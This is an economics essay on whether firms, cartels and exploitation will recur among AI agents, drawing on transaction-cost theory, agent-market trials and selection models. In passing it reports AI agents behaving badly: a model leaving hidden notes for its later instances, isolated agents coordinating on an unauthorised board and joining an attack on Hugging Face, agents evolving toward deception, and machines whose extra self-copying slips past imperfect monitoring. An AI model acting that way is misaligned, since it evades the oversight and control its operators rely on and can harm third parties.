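# Whether the historical patterns of firms, coalitions and exploitation will hold among AI agents

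## The question and the terms it uses

Industrial organisation is the branch of economics that studies how an economy divides production among firms and markets, and how firms compete or combine. A carmaker, for example, can buy glass from a supplier or make its own. Five cement makers in one region can undercut each other or agree on a price. Economists in the field try to explain which of these happens and who profits. Nearly all of their evidence comes from economies in which people did the work and the bargaining. AI systems now do a little of both, and some economists have begun to work out what would change if AI systems did most of it.

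The question concerns three patterns in human economies, the first of which is the firm. A firm brings many workers and their tools under one direction instead of buying each piece of work on a market. By the end of the 1920s, for example, Ford's River Rouge plant near Detroit took in iron ore and coal and turned out finished cars, using its own steelworks and glassworks. Economists mostly explain firms by transaction costs, which are the costs of finding a partner, agreeing on terms and enforcing them.

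A coalition is a group of separate parties that coordinate their actions for joint gain. In 1924 the largest light bulb makers, including Osram and Philips, formed the Phoebus cartel, which gave each member a sales quota and fined members whose bulbs lasted much longer than 1,000 hours.

Exploitation roughly means that a strong party profits from a weak party's poor alternatives, though philosophers and economists define it in several ways. For example, after the American Civil War, many freed families in the South farmed a landlord's cotton fields for a share of the crop. They bought food and seed on credit, at whatever prices and interest the landlord or local merchant chose, and often owed more at harvest than their share was worth.

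### Agents, principals and two cases

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks, including transactions, with little human direction. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey chapter written for economists, gives an example of a task an agent might be given, which is to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The agent would have to buy, sell and negotiate to do this. A system that finds a pair of shoes, negotiates the price and pays for them is also an agent in this sense, but a chatbot that only recommends the shoes is not.

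The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The word comes from economics, where an agent always acts for someone, as a manager acts for shareholders. In computing, an agent is a system that acts, whether or not it acts for anyone. The consequences are quite different depending on whether an agent has a principal.

In the delegate case, an AI agent bargains for a human principal with the principal's money, and the principal keeps the gains. The cleanest trial so far is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, the company's model Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy. It then ran a week-long classified market in which each employee's agent had $100 to spend, posted offers and negotiated in ordinary language. The agents made 186 deals without human approval, worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees later met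 to exchange the goods.

The commercial agents of 2026 are also mostly delegates, with tighter limits. When Muse, Meta's personal agent, buys something, Stripe, a payments company, charges a payment method the user has already saved or issues a card that works only for the approved purchase. Hill's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes Stripe's one-time cards as backed by the user's own cards and bank accounts. Claude Duet, Anthropic's application for small businesses, waits for the owner's approval before each purchase, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic adds Stripe Link and MCP to Claude Duet*. None of these agents has money of its own, so if one gets the better of another, one person has got the better of another through software.

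In the independent-party case, the agent itself holds resources (money, computing time, contracts) and pursues its own goals. "Goals" here means the outcomes that an agent's training disposes it to bring about, whether or not anybody asked for them. This definition leaves open whether the agent has feelings.

This case is mostly theory so far. An earlier version of Hadfield and Koh's chapter describes a 2023 model by the economists Ely and Szentes, in which machines can make either goods for people or more copies of themselves. Some machines are "mutants" that multiply faster than one for one. When nobody can perfectly tell the mutants from the well-behaved machines, the mutants spread in every stable outcome and human consumption falls to zero. That result depends heavily on the failure to tell them apart, so it is about imperfect information at least as much as about machines.

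One might expect the technology to settle which case applies. It doesn't, and a small simulation by Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, makes the point neatly. They took sixteen providers of route-planning software and sixteen exact copies, and let them serve eight customers who posted sixty-four tasks. Under one set of rules each copy entered the market as a new supplier with its own account, which made forty participants. Under another the copy stayed the licensed capacity of its original owner: a temporary program did each task, never held an account and disappeared, and the owner collected the fee. That made twenty-four participants. Under a third set of rules the copies became successors that shared the original's obligations. The technical record of the work was identical in all three runs, down to the completion times. Whether a copy is a party to the economy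 or a piece of somebody's equipment was a choice about rules. (Every task succeeded, and the authors make no claim about which rules are efficient.)

The boundary between a delegate and an independent party can also blur because a delegate may not do quite what its principal wants. In Project Deal, one agent bought its principal the exact snowboard he already owned. Hadfield and Koh compare the general problem to writing a contract, because no designer can specify in advance everything that matters, so nobody can be sure what a trained system is optimising. A delegate starts to look like an independent party if it strays far enough from its principal's wishes and has enough money to spend.

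### How AI agents differ from human workers

Seven differences matter for what follows. Some are matters of degree, and several come with a catch.

- An operator can copy an AI agent exactly, skills included, for the price of running the copy. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, build an economic model partly on this fact. Human skill is in fixed supply, so people with rare skills earn a premium, and copying does away with that premium.
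- Another party may be able to read an agent's code before dealing with it. Hadfield and Koh note that an agent could then make its own move depend on what the code contains, which no human negotiator can do with another person's mind. The catch is that present agents run on neural networks with hundreds of billions of parameters, and possession of the file is a long way from understanding it. The owner also has to be willing to show it.
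- An operator can erase an agent's memory, or assign memory and identity separately. An agent with no record of past dealings cannot hold a cheating partner to account. Agents may also affect what they retain: Hadfield and Koh cite a safety test in which Claude tried to leave hidden notes for later instances of itself.
- Agents are fast. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, point out that such systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so that people often cannot supervise them as they go. Their precedent is automated share trading, which most accounts blame for the "flash crash" of 2010.
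- Agents need no food or rest, and they need not dislike work. Hadfield and Koh suggest that designers could in principle build agents that never shirk, which would make much supervision pointless. This sits awkwardly with their own doubt about whether designers know what their agents optimise.
- Agents do need computing power, all the time. As Gurney and Morstatter put it, copying relocates scarcity without abolishing it. Skill becomes cheap, and the machines that run it stay expensive. For an independent agent the loss of computing power is the nearest equivalent to hunger, and whoever controls the supply can switch it off.
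- An agent can be property. A company can own an agent, rent it out, alter its goals or delete it, while international law forbids anyone to own a human worker.

The same property of an agent can help one party and hurt another. Copying makes an agent easy to replace, which weakens its bargaining position if it is an independent party, but it gives a principal who owns the agent more capacity.

### Surplus and outside option

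This report also uses two terms from bargaining theory, which the sale of a broken folding bike can illustrate. Project Deal ran four versions of its market in parallel, and in some of them a weaker Claude model stood in for the stronger one. The same buyer paid $65 for the bike when the stronger model represented the seller and $38 when the weaker one did.

Suppose the bike is worth $30 to the seller if she keeps it, and the buyer can get an equally good one elsewhere for $80. These are their outside options, meaning what each gets if they refuse the deal. The surplus is the total the two gain by making the deal, which here is $80 − $30 = $50. Any price between $30 and $80 leaves both better off, and the price determines only how they split the $50. At $65, the seller gains $35 and the buyer gains $15, while at $38, the seller gains $8 and the buyer gains $42.

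If a rival buyer then offers $60, the seller's outside option rises from $30 to $60 and the surplus from selling to the original buyer shrinks to $20. The original buyer can no longer get the bike for $38, however good his agent is. The rival's offer has strengthened the seller's position without any change in her agent's skill.

Wages follow the same logic. In a small example economy that Imas and colleagues use to introduce their model, anyone who stays out of production gets 0.25. Six programmers who form a firm earn 1.49 each, about six times as much, because buyers want far more of their output than six people can supply.

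A delegate's relevant outside option is its principal's. An independent agent has its own outside option, which may be very poor if somebody else can switch the agent off.

### How far agents already trade and work together

As of December 2026 agents buy very little. The New York Times' *Who Used A.I. Agents to Shop Over Black Friday?* (2026) reports that they bought about $20 million of goods for their owners over the busiest shopping week of the year. ENTER.CO's *Compras con agentes de IA* (2026) explains that this figure covers orders through Link, Stripe's digital wallet. The agents' orders equal about 0.05 per cent of the roughly $40 billion in total payments that Stripe handled in the same period of 2025. This somewhat understates the agents' share, because Link carries only part of the agent purchases that pass through Stripe. The consultancy Bain estimates that agents account for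 0.4 per cent of online transactions worldwide and 0.2 per cent of their value, according to iProUP's *Récord de compras con agentes de IA en Black Friday* (2026).

Agent spending through Link was 95 per cent higher on Black Friday than on the Friday before, but American online retail spending as a whole more than tripled, from $3.8 billion to $13.1 billion, according to Adobe data reported in COINTURK's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı*. COINTURK also relays a count of 68.3 million agent payments on blockchains in the third quarter of 2026, worth $3.7 million, or about five cents each on average. The count is second-hand and comes from a cryptocurrency site, but if it is right, agents already make large numbers of payments that are too small for most people to bother making.

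Part of the reason is that agents still shop badly. In a test by the card company Visa, 22 agents made fifteen purchases each, and only 57 per cent of the purchases fitted the request. Another part is that sellers can keep agents out. Walmart and Sephora admit shopping agents, while Amazon, eBay, United Airlines and Kohl's restrict or block them, according to etailment's *KI-Shopping-Agenten* (2026). All these numbers are partial. Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) note in *The Agentic Economy* that nobody yet has harmonised worldwide data on the tasks that firms delegate to AI.

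Agents also work in groups. *MiniCorp* (2026) describes a company with AI agents in roles including chief executive, supply chain, finance and advertising. They exchanged 15,970 messages, though the paper concedes that this count doesn't show whether any message changed what the firm did. The agent in charge of quality could detect a defect but had no authority to hold back the goods, so it bypassed the chief executive and dealt directly with the supply chain agent, a kind of workaround common in human offices.

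In July 2026, a less orderly group of agents coordinated during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, without trading and without any principal asking them to. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported the following month that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

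### The question in exact form

In a May 2026 research agenda, Anthropic (2026) asked what happens to industrial organisation if three people can do work that used to take three hundred. It also asked whether firms might instead grow larger, because AI makes it easier to centralise knowledge. The same technology could therefore make firms smaller or larger, and there are historical precedents for both. "Will history repeat itself among AI agents?" is too broad a question. It has to be about a specific pattern, and whether the cause of that pattern still operates when the parties can copy themselves or read each other's code.

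The question also has to include how power and information are distributed. Power means control over things that others need, above all computing power, and therefore over their outside options. Information means what each party knows about the deal and about the other side. The exact question is therefore which pattern (firm, coalition or exploitation), produced by which cause, will recur among AI agents, and under which distribution of power and information.

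## Whether human history is evidence about AI agents

People who expect AI agents to form firms or cartels usually reason from history. Human economies kept producing these things, so an economy of agents probably will too. Written out in full, this argument from history has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A pattern recurred in human economies.
2. A known cause produced it.
3. The cause works only under certain conditions.
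4. AI agents meet those conditions.
5. So the pattern will recur among AI agents.

In many countries, people with only one lender have paid very high interest. Some cotton farmers, for example, owed more at harvest than their share of the crop was worth. The usual explanation is that the lender had no competitor nearby, which applies only if the borrower can't go elsewhere. An AI agent that can rent computing power from only one company seems to meet this condition, but one that can switch suppliers overnight does not.

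Each premise could be wrong. Some economic historians explain the farmers' interest rates mainly by the risk of default. If they are right, the second premise is wrong about the cause. For an agent, it would then matter whether the lender can collect automatically, not how many lenders the agent has.

### What past business and software suggest

In *How lumpy AI services?* (2019), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argues for relying on past patterns. He was defending the engineer Eric Drexler's forecast that advanced AI would consist of many narrow services, such as translation or software testing, often sold by separate firms. Many people worried about AI expected a few powerful general agents instead.

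Hanson thinks people have made this mistake before. Marx and Engels predicted that each industry would end up with one main monopolist and that the monopolists would merge into a few giants. He writes that most scholars today don't expect this even of unregulated firms. He sees a similar error among novice programmers, who underestimate how hard it is to build a large program without dividing it into parts. He thinks people who write about AI risk too often presume that the histories of firms and programming are irrelevant.

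He also gives a reason why firms stay limited, which economists call the "make or buy" decision. A firm does better to make something itself when it has to fit closely with the firm's main decisions, or when it is hard to write a useful contract with an outsider. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient.

Hanson quotes three critics of Drexler's forecast. Rohin Shah argued that deep learning has shown that a system trained on a whole task beats one assembled from hand-designed parts, so a single general agent should eventually outperform a collection of services at most tasks. Peter McCluskey distrusted extrapolation from ordinary software practice because the situation is new, though he had little confidence in any alternative. A third critic objected that many complex tasks don't divide easily into parts. Hanson replied that even the best machine learning systems have a lot of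 internal structure, and that systems of much larger scope will need more.

The failed predictions are the weaker part of Hanson's case. They show that forecasters underrated the disadvantages of size in firms made of people, and those disadvantages may come from human limits that agents lack. The make-or-buy argument is more useful because it gives a cause whose conditions we can check for among agents, namely a need for close coordination and contracts that are hard to write.

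Events since 2019 haven't settled the dispute. In Project Deal, one general-purpose model did the interviewing, advertising and haggling, which favours Shah's view. But MiniCorp divided a company's work among agents with separate roles, much as Hanson would expect. If the same model runs in every role, it is hard to say whether the company is one large system or many small ones.

### A large record of one kind of worker

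Gurney and Morstatter argue that the human record, despite its vast number of observations, is "of size one in the capacities that matter for agents". The participants in every firm and auction it covers were people, who have private minds, learn skills slowly and each persist as a single person. Similarly, a drug trial with ten thousand adults is weak evidence about how the drug will affect a child.

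The paper's example is an ordinary service contract with a plumber, who has the skill, does the work, is responsible for any leaks and collects the fee. Software can separate these roles. A company can copy the skill without copying the account that collects the fee, and run it in a program that exists for one job.

Their simulation of copied route-planning software puts this to work. The sixty-four tasks competed for four slots of computing power, and each customer set aside the payment in advance. The software did exactly the same work under all three sets of rules, which differed as follows:

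| What the copy is | Participants at the end | Who owes the work | Who gets the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new supplier | 40 | The supplier that takes the task, original or copy | The same supplier |
| Licensed capacity of the original | 24, plus 64 temporary programs without accounts | The temporary program | The original provider |
| A successor of the original | 40, including 16 successors | The original and its successor jointly | Whichever of them does the work |

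In the third and strangest arrangement, a successor inherits the original's standing commitment but none of its money, and when either completes a task, both are released from the duty to do it. Gurney and Morstatter looked for a human equivalent in service contracts, licensing, agency, group commitments and the law on corporate succession, but found only arrangements that resemble parts of it.

This matters for the fourth premise because some of the conditions to check depend more on rules than on technology. A legislature or a platform could change a copy's status from rival to equipment or heir without changing the software.

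Gurney and Morstatter acknowledge the simulation's limits. Every task succeeded, so it never tested what happens when a joint duty fails. All the original providers began with empty accounts, so it didn't matter that successors inherit no money. The researchers also say the exercise is not evidence about incentives, equilibrium or realism. The programs didn't choose among the rules either, so the result shows that an unfamiliar institution can run, but not that anyone would adopt it. Someone defending history as evidence could reply that people might also have run many odd institutions, but settled on a few. Gurney and Morstatter allow for this, writing that if a careful search for workable institutions keeps returning to the familiar ones, that would be the first evidence from search that human institutions have causes deeper than human constraints.

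### Why relabelling people as agents is risky

The economists Hadfield and Koh give four reasons against simply replacing "worker" or "consumer" with "AI agent" in existing economic models. They acknowledge that there is some support for doing so. Several experiments have found that language models choose roughly as the textbook agent does, and where they depart from the textbook, they may make the same mistakes as people.

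They think there is too little evidence, even about current models. Other researchers have questioned whether these models have stable preferences, and few have studied whether they have stable beliefs. The technology also changes fast, so a finding about one generation may not hold for the next. This applies to their own evidence too, since they cite a 2024 test of strategic reasoning in which the best model did only 33 per cent better than guessing, a result of little use for judging the models of late 2026. A further reason is that small differences between people and agents can grow when many agents interact. Their last reason is doubt about what trained systems optimise, which matters most in open-ended settings. In one experiment, a model that researchers had trained to write insecure code also suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin.

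An auction experiment shows how small differences can grow. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith with AI agents in place of people. It used a double auction, the format of most stock exchanges, in which buyers post bids, sellers post asks, and a trade happens when the two meet. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers each knew only their own price limit, which was between $0.75 and $3.25. Theory predicts six trades a round at $2.00. Smith's human traders came close to this price within five rounds, as the typical gap between their prices and $2.00 fell from 11.8 to 3.5 per cent.

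None of the three models that Struski and colleagues tried did as well. With the smallest, from OpenAI, the gap fell from 27.6 to 11.7 per cent. With a large Google model, the gap showed no clear trend and ended at 28.1 per cent. Agents running on a large OpenAI model kept improving their offers by one cent and often never agreed on a price. In their fourth round they averaged 2.2 trades, and the market realised only 36 per cent of the possible gains. Holding out for another cent is sensible for one trader, but when every trader does it, most of the possible gains are lost.

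The comparison is weakened by its human figures, which come from a single session, and by the 300-turn limit on each round of the agents' market, which puts slow hagglers at a disadvantage. Other experiments have also had different results. The literature review in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) cites one study of asset markets in which language models kept prices nearer to fundamental value than people do, with smaller bubbles, and another that found limits on rationality much like those of people. So a model of human traders can be wrong about agents in either direction.

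### Habits learned from human text

Companies train language models on a great deal of human writing, including accounts of how people trade, bargain and cheat. An agent may therefore imitate human behavior even when nothing in its situation calls for it. For instance, it might refuse an insultingly low offer, though it has no pride to protect and would be better off accepting.

Researchers can look for such habits on a large scale on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) covers more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. It reports many of the statistical regularities found in human communities, along with some distinctive ones.

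*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) reports that in the site's first three and a half days, a few agents did much of the posting and any two agents were about three steps apart, as in human networks. Many kinds of networks have these properties, so the resemblance doesn't by itself show that the agents picked up human social life from their training. The agents' language was less familiar, with phrases such as "my human" that have no real parallel on ordinary social media. The author also could not verify that all the posts came from autonomous agents.

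If AI agents repeat a pattern from human history, that is weak evidence that the cause is similar. The cause matters because behavior that comes only from imitation can disappear when a developer retrains the model or when the behavior starts to cost money.

### Selection among agents

Selection can move agents away from human patterns of behaviour. If owners copy the agents that make money and drop those that lose it, behaviour shifts towards whatever is profitable, whether or not people ever behaved that way.

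In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) put twenty agents into a market for answers to arithmetic problems. The agents all ran on the same Claude model and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. Each began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In another, wrong answers had no penalty, but each token (a word or piece of a word) the agent wrote cost 1 unit. When an agent went bankrupt, a new agent replaced it, using a reworded copy of a profitable agent's prompt.

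After 25 rounds, average accuracy had risen from 37 to 94 per cent in the first market and fallen from 37 to 10 per cent in the second. The agents had no memory or feedback and hadn't been told how the market paid, so strategy can't explain the change. In the second market, an agent that wrote 309 tokens per answer, the average at the start, lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. Agents with terser prompts lasted longer, but terse agents get sums wrong because they skip the working. In eight of the ten runs of this market, all the final agents descended from one founder.

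The researchers also ran a control in which they replaced agents at random. Accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent, which was not statistically significant but may mean that rewording alone tends to improve prompts. That could explain part of the rise to 94 per cent, but not the fall to 10 per cent, since accuracy rose in the control.

*Evolving Deception* (2026) similarly reports that agents revising their own strategies under competition drifted towards deception, even where honest strategies remained viable. The agents also increasingly offered justifications for it.

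### How far selection could go

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models selection among machines that make their own successors. The economy has a fixed supply of electricity, and each firm runs one machine. A machine of type h puts its first h units of output into copies of itself and the rest into goods for people. The best type for people is h = 1, which replaces itself once and then makes only goods. Firms decide how much electricity each machine gets, so people can always unplug one, but they can't rewrite its software.

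Now suppose that a copying error produces a few machines with h slightly above 1. What follows depends on what buyers can see.

If buyers can identify every type, each type can have its own price. When the price of mutants is zero, a firm gains nothing by producing them, so it gives each mutant too little electricity to make more than one copy, and mutants stay rare. But if all types sell at the same price, mutants spread even though everyone can recognise them.

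If buyers can't tell the types apart at all, a mutant gets as much electricity as any other machine. A mutant with h = 1.01 then multiplies by 1.01 each generation, and the only stable outcome is an economy in which machines make only machines.

The surprising case lies in between. Buyers see a reading for each machine, equal to the number of copies its maker produced plus a random error between −a and +a. A normal machine makes one copy, so its reading never exceeds 1 + a. Assume the worst for the mutants, that buyers scrap every copy with a higher reading. A mutant line still grows in each generation by a factor of at least

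h × G(1 + a − h),

where G(x) is the probability that the error is x or less. The first term is the number of copies, and the second is the chance that they pass as normal.

Suppose the error is usually close to zero but can reach 0.1 in either direction, with a triangular distribution. A mutant that makes 1.05 copies fails the check one time in eight. Its growth factor is 1.05 × 0.875, or about 0.92, so it may well die out. A mutant that makes 1.01 copies fails only one time in 200, so its growth factor is 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005. Its line grows by about half a per cent per generation, which multiplies it more than a hundredfold in a thousand generations. More accurate readings don't prevent this, because a mutant that makes even fewer extra copies can still spread. Ely and Szentes prove that if the readings are at all imperfect, the only stable outcome is the one with no goods for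 people.

The theorem is less general than it sounds. The proof works only if errors become steadily rarer towards their limits. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, the 1.01 mutant would fail one time in 20. Since 1.01 × 0.95 is about 0.96, the formula would no longer show that the mutant spreads. The model's buyers also judge each machine by one reading, whereas a buyer who kept records on a whole line of machines would eventually notice a persistent excess of 1 per cent.

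People may also choose with more foresight than these buyers do. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine* that intelligent human planners select AI systems and can pick traits such as docility and obedience, so even a ruthless market need not produce selfish machines. They agree that systems that reproduced without human supervision could be a grave danger. But the arithmetic market suggests a difficulty even for planners. Its rules put a price on words but not on mistakes, and accuracy still collapsed because it was linked to the number of words.

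Selection can also support using history as evidence about AI agents, because profit and bankruptcy determine which human firms survive, often without their managers knowing why. If a historical pattern came from this process, its cause also applies to agents. A pattern that came from human temperament may appear at first because agents imitate people, then fade if it loses money.

### Trade without people

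Animals, plants and microbes also exchange goods and services, which partly answers the objection that human history is a sample of one. *Biological trade and markets* (Hammerstein and Noë, 2016) reviews the theory of biological markets, which covers exchanges where at least one side can choose its partners.

For example, cleaner fish on coral reefs eat parasites off larger "client" fish, but they would rather eat the client's protective mucus, and biologists call it cheating when they do. Some clients range widely and can visit another cleaner, while those that live in a small territory with only one cleaner get worse service. Similarly, when researchers made a low-ranking female vervet monkey the only one who could provide food to her group, the others groomed her a lot. When a second female could provide it too, the grooming dropped significantly.

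Like the stay-at-home fish, the cotton farmers lacked alternatives and got a bad deal. Fish have no money, contracts, courts or human minds, so the link between the two doesn't depend on any of these.

Bacteria are closer to software, because they reproduce by copying themselves. Soya beans trade carbohydrates for nitrogen with bacteria in their roots, and they reduce supplies to the parts of the root where the bacteria deliver no nitrogen. The Hawaiian bobtail squid feeds glowing bacteria that hide its silhouette from below. It expels 90 to 95 per cent of them every day and gets rid of those that stay dark. The squid presumably cannot measure light perfectly, yet the arrangement has lasted, which is some reason to doubt that imperfect monitoring always ends in catastrophe. It may have lasted because each young squid starts with a few bacteria from the sea, so those that don't glow have little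 time to build up.

The biological evidence doesn't cover some of the most distinctive features of human economies. Hammerstein and Noë think the standard economic model of a market is of little use in biology because it assumes enforced contracts. Without enforcement, choosing among partners helps only if the chooser can judge them beforehand. Male fruit flies pass females a toxic protein that shortens the females' lives, and competition among males doesn't stop this because a female can't test for the protein before mating. Choice can even backfire. The review *Game theory in biology* notes that switching partners also lets cheats exploit one partner after another.

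Supply and demand also sometimes fail to predict how animals treat their partners. *The interplay between satiation and temptation drives cleaner fish Labroides dimidiatus foraging* (Triki, Li Richter and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers removed half the cleaners from a reef. The remaining cleaners had more clients competing for them and could have cheated more, but the clients' jolts, which are a sign of bites, did not become more frequent. In new experiments, Triki and colleagues found that well-fed cleaners cheated less than hungry ones, except when the temptation was high. Market position alone did not determine how the fish treated their clients, because appetite also mattered.

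### Name the cause, name its conditions, check them

History can therefore be used as evidence about AI agents, but only if we assess each pattern separately. For each one, we need to identify what caused it and what conditions that cause depends on, then check whether AI agents meet those conditions.

Captive customers get bad deals because they have no alternative. One condition is that the customer can't switch suppliers without too great a loss. Another is that the supplier can treat captive customers worse without driving away the mobile ones, as cleaner fish do. An independent agent that runs only on one company's machines meets the first condition. If the agent is a delegate, we have to check whether its principal is captive, because the principal may be able to drop the agent and shop elsewhere even if the agent can't move.

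If a historical pattern depended on a condition that doesn't hold among AI agents, history is not evidence that the pattern will recur among them. The pattern could still appear for another reason. Agents might imitate it from human text, or an ability that people lack, such as reading a partner's code before a deal, might have the same effect as the missing condition.

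## Why firms exist and whether AI agents would need them

Economists in the 1930s taught that prices direct workers and materials to wherever they are most useful. Within a company, though, a worker usually changes departments because a manager orders it. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why anyone needs managers, or firms, if prices can allocate workers and materials.

Economists have since given four main answers. Using a market takes time and money. Once someone has made an investment, a business partner can take advantage of it. Nobody can see how hard each member of a team works. Contracts leave things out, so it matters who has the right to decide what they don't cover. AI agents affect each of these problems differently.

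### The cost of using a market

Coase argued that firms exist because buyers in a market have to discover prices and negotiate a separate contract for every purchase. A firm replaces many contracts with one, in which a worker agrees to follow an employer's directions, within limits, in return for a wage. This is most useful when employers don't yet know what work they will need. An office that hires a clerk for a year doesn't have to know in advance which letters the clerk will write. In Coase's account, a firm takes on more work until doing one more thing itself would cost as much as buying it.

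Coase also considered whether some people might accept lower pay to have a boss, or pay to be one, but he thought neither was common. A sales tax encourages firms, because it falls on purchases and not on the same work done in-house, though he doubted that taxes had created firms in the first place. AI agents have no obvious equivalent of a preference for having a boss, but a sales tax would favour firms whether people or AI agents did the work.

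In *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue that AI agents could remove much of the cost that Coase described. An agent could learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and check compliance very cheaply. It can ask for many quotes at once and, because it uses only computing power, haggle for much longer than a person would. It might start negotiating a summer 2027 rental in January 2026. The economists expect large shifts in what firms make and what they buy once agents do this work well. Agents still make many mistakes when they shop, so this is mostly a forecast.

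The economists also name some new costs. One is congestion. When an agent can write a customised job application for almost nothing, employers receive so many that it becomes harder to pick the right person. Another is price obfuscation, since sellers who face good shopping agents may make their prices harder to compare. Price differences between sellers mostly survived the internet, though many economists had expected it to eliminate them. Traders may also have to pay for proof of who is behind an agent, since one person can pose as many people.

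It can also be hard to tell an agent what to look for. Someone selling a house mainly wants a high price and a quick sale, while someone buying one may care about dozens of things, including the schools, the commute and the size of the rooms. A company that buys specialised parts probably has a similarly long list.

Even if markets do become much cheaper to use, firms won't necessarily shrink, because agents also make work inside firms cheaper. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) gives a simple formula for legal work. Suppose a company needs q contracts reviewed each year. An outside law firm charges p for each. Doing it in-house costs c for each, plus a fixed amount F a year for keeping up the necessary knowledge and supervision. If p is greater than c, in-house work is the better choice once q reaches

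F / (p − c).

Say that F is $60,000, c is $200 and p is $500. The company should then do the work itself if it has at least 200 contracts a year. The threshold moves as follows when AI halves some of these costs:

| What AI makes half as expensive | F | c | p | Contracts a year needed to justify in-house work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $60,000 | $200 | $500 | 200 |
| In-house work only | $30,000 | $100 | $500 | 75 |
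| Outside work only | $60,000 | $200 | $250 | 1,200 |
| Both | $30,000 | $100 | $250 | 200 |

If all costs fall by the same proportion, the threshold doesn't move. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, the economist Oliver Williamson (2009) made the general point that showing a transaction cost is large explains nothing unless the cost differs between markets and firms. He also recalled that transaction costs once had a bad name among economists, because someone could always find one to explain any arrangement after the fact. Forecasts about AI run the same risk, since the claim that agents lower transaction costs can support a prediction of smaller firms or of larger ones, depending on which costs the forecaster has in mind.

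### A market of many small suppliers

In *The Headless Firm*, Klein and Wieczorek (2026) expect large firms to give way to many small, specialised agents, at least in fields such as law, medicine and software, where knowledge changes quickly. A customer would state a goal to a single interface, and a thin layer of shared technical standards would pass the work to competing suppliers. Both authors disclose that they are founders of Mantix, a company that builds infrastructure for this kind of business.

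Klein and Wieczorek's argument is about how the cost of connecting suppliers grows with their number. If every supplier needs a custom-built connection to every other, 10 suppliers need 45 connections and 100 suppliers need 4,950. If each connects once to a shared standard, 100 suppliers need only 100. Earlier business software used rigid data formats for a similar purpose, but these broke whenever anyone changed their system. Klein and Wieczorek think language models can avoid this by translating between formats as they go.

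This part of the argument is plausible but somewhat overstated. Few markets needed all 4,950 connections, since most suppliers have no reason to deal with most others. Much of the saving also comes from the shared standard, which people can adopt without AI agents.

The more important part concerns checking the work. In the model, the cost of checking a task that involves k suppliers is

b·k^γ + d·q·k².

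The first term is the cost of checking each supplier's contribution separately. The authors assume that γ is below 1, meaning that the same tests work for many suppliers, so doubling the number of suppliers less than doubles the cost. The second term is for tasks whose contributions must agree with one another, such as a contract and the invoices based on it. The variable q can be read as the probability that a task needs this check, and k² appears because each pair of suppliers may need comparing. The constants b and d are prices.

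Suppose γ is ½, q is 0.1, and b and d are both 1. A task with four suppliers then costs 2 + 1.6 = 3.6 to check. A task with sixteen costs 4 + 25.6 = 29.6, about eight times as much for four times as many suppliers.

So the number of suppliers in the market matters less than the number working on each task, k. Specialisation tends to increase k, which weakens the argument. If four narrower agents share an insurance claim that one agent used to handle, k rises from one to four. The more finely the market divides the work, as Klein and Wieczorek predict it will, the more the expensive term matters.

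They do recognise that the arrangement can fail. They say it fails if q grows in proportion to the number of suppliers in the market, but q can't keep growing like that for long because it can't exceed 1. A small, constant q is also enough to make the arrangement fail if tasks come to involve more suppliers.

They limit their prediction to work that mostly involves reading or is easy to reverse, and they exclude bank ledgers and safety-critical systems. Within those limits the model may well be right. But so far they offer only anecdotes, such as that connecting a new tool through a shared standard often takes about the same small effort each time. They propose two tests but leave both to later work: whether the cost of adding a supplier stays constant as the market grows, and whether the cost of coordination per task stays roughly steady.

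Klein and Wieczorek have a separate reason for expecting small suppliers to win where knowledge changes quickly. A specialist can spread the cost of keeping up with new law or new medicine over hundreds of clients, while a large firm has to bear the full cost in every field it covers. In slower-moving industries such as logistics and manufacturing, they expect AI to make firms larger.

The same logic explains why companies have usually bought software instead of writing it. But if coding agents make software cheap enough to write, sharing the cost with other customers matters less, and a company may drop its supplier and write its own software. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) compares this possibility to open-source software, which is free to use but has not replaced paid software everywhere. Someone still has to choose the program, adapt it, check it and keep it working. Whether companies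 with coding agents build their own software or keep buying it probably depends on how cheap those steps become.

### Investments that tie one side to the other

Williamson's explanation of firms starts from what happens after two parties make a deal. A market works well if a supplier's equipment is generic, because either side can find another partner. But if the equipment suits only one customer, each side depends on the other. A contract written years earlier may not cover a large, unexpected change, and then one side can exploit the other's dependence. Williamson argued that a single firm handles such changes better than two parties bound by a contract.

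The pattern seems to hold in business software. According to *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026), research broadly supports the prediction that companies build highly specific applications themselves and buy generic ones, though supplier maturity and other factors also matter.

Economists call this kind of exploitation hold-up, and it can prevent an investment that would benefit both sides. Suppose a supplier has to spend 50, which it can't recover, to adapt a machine to one customer's product, and this will create a gain of 90 later. If the two bargain over the 90 after the supplier has spent the money, and split it equally, the supplier receives 45 and has lost 5. A supplier that expects this refuses to invest, and together they miss out on a net gain of 90 − 50 = 40. One firm that owned both businesses would receive the whole 90 and make the investment.

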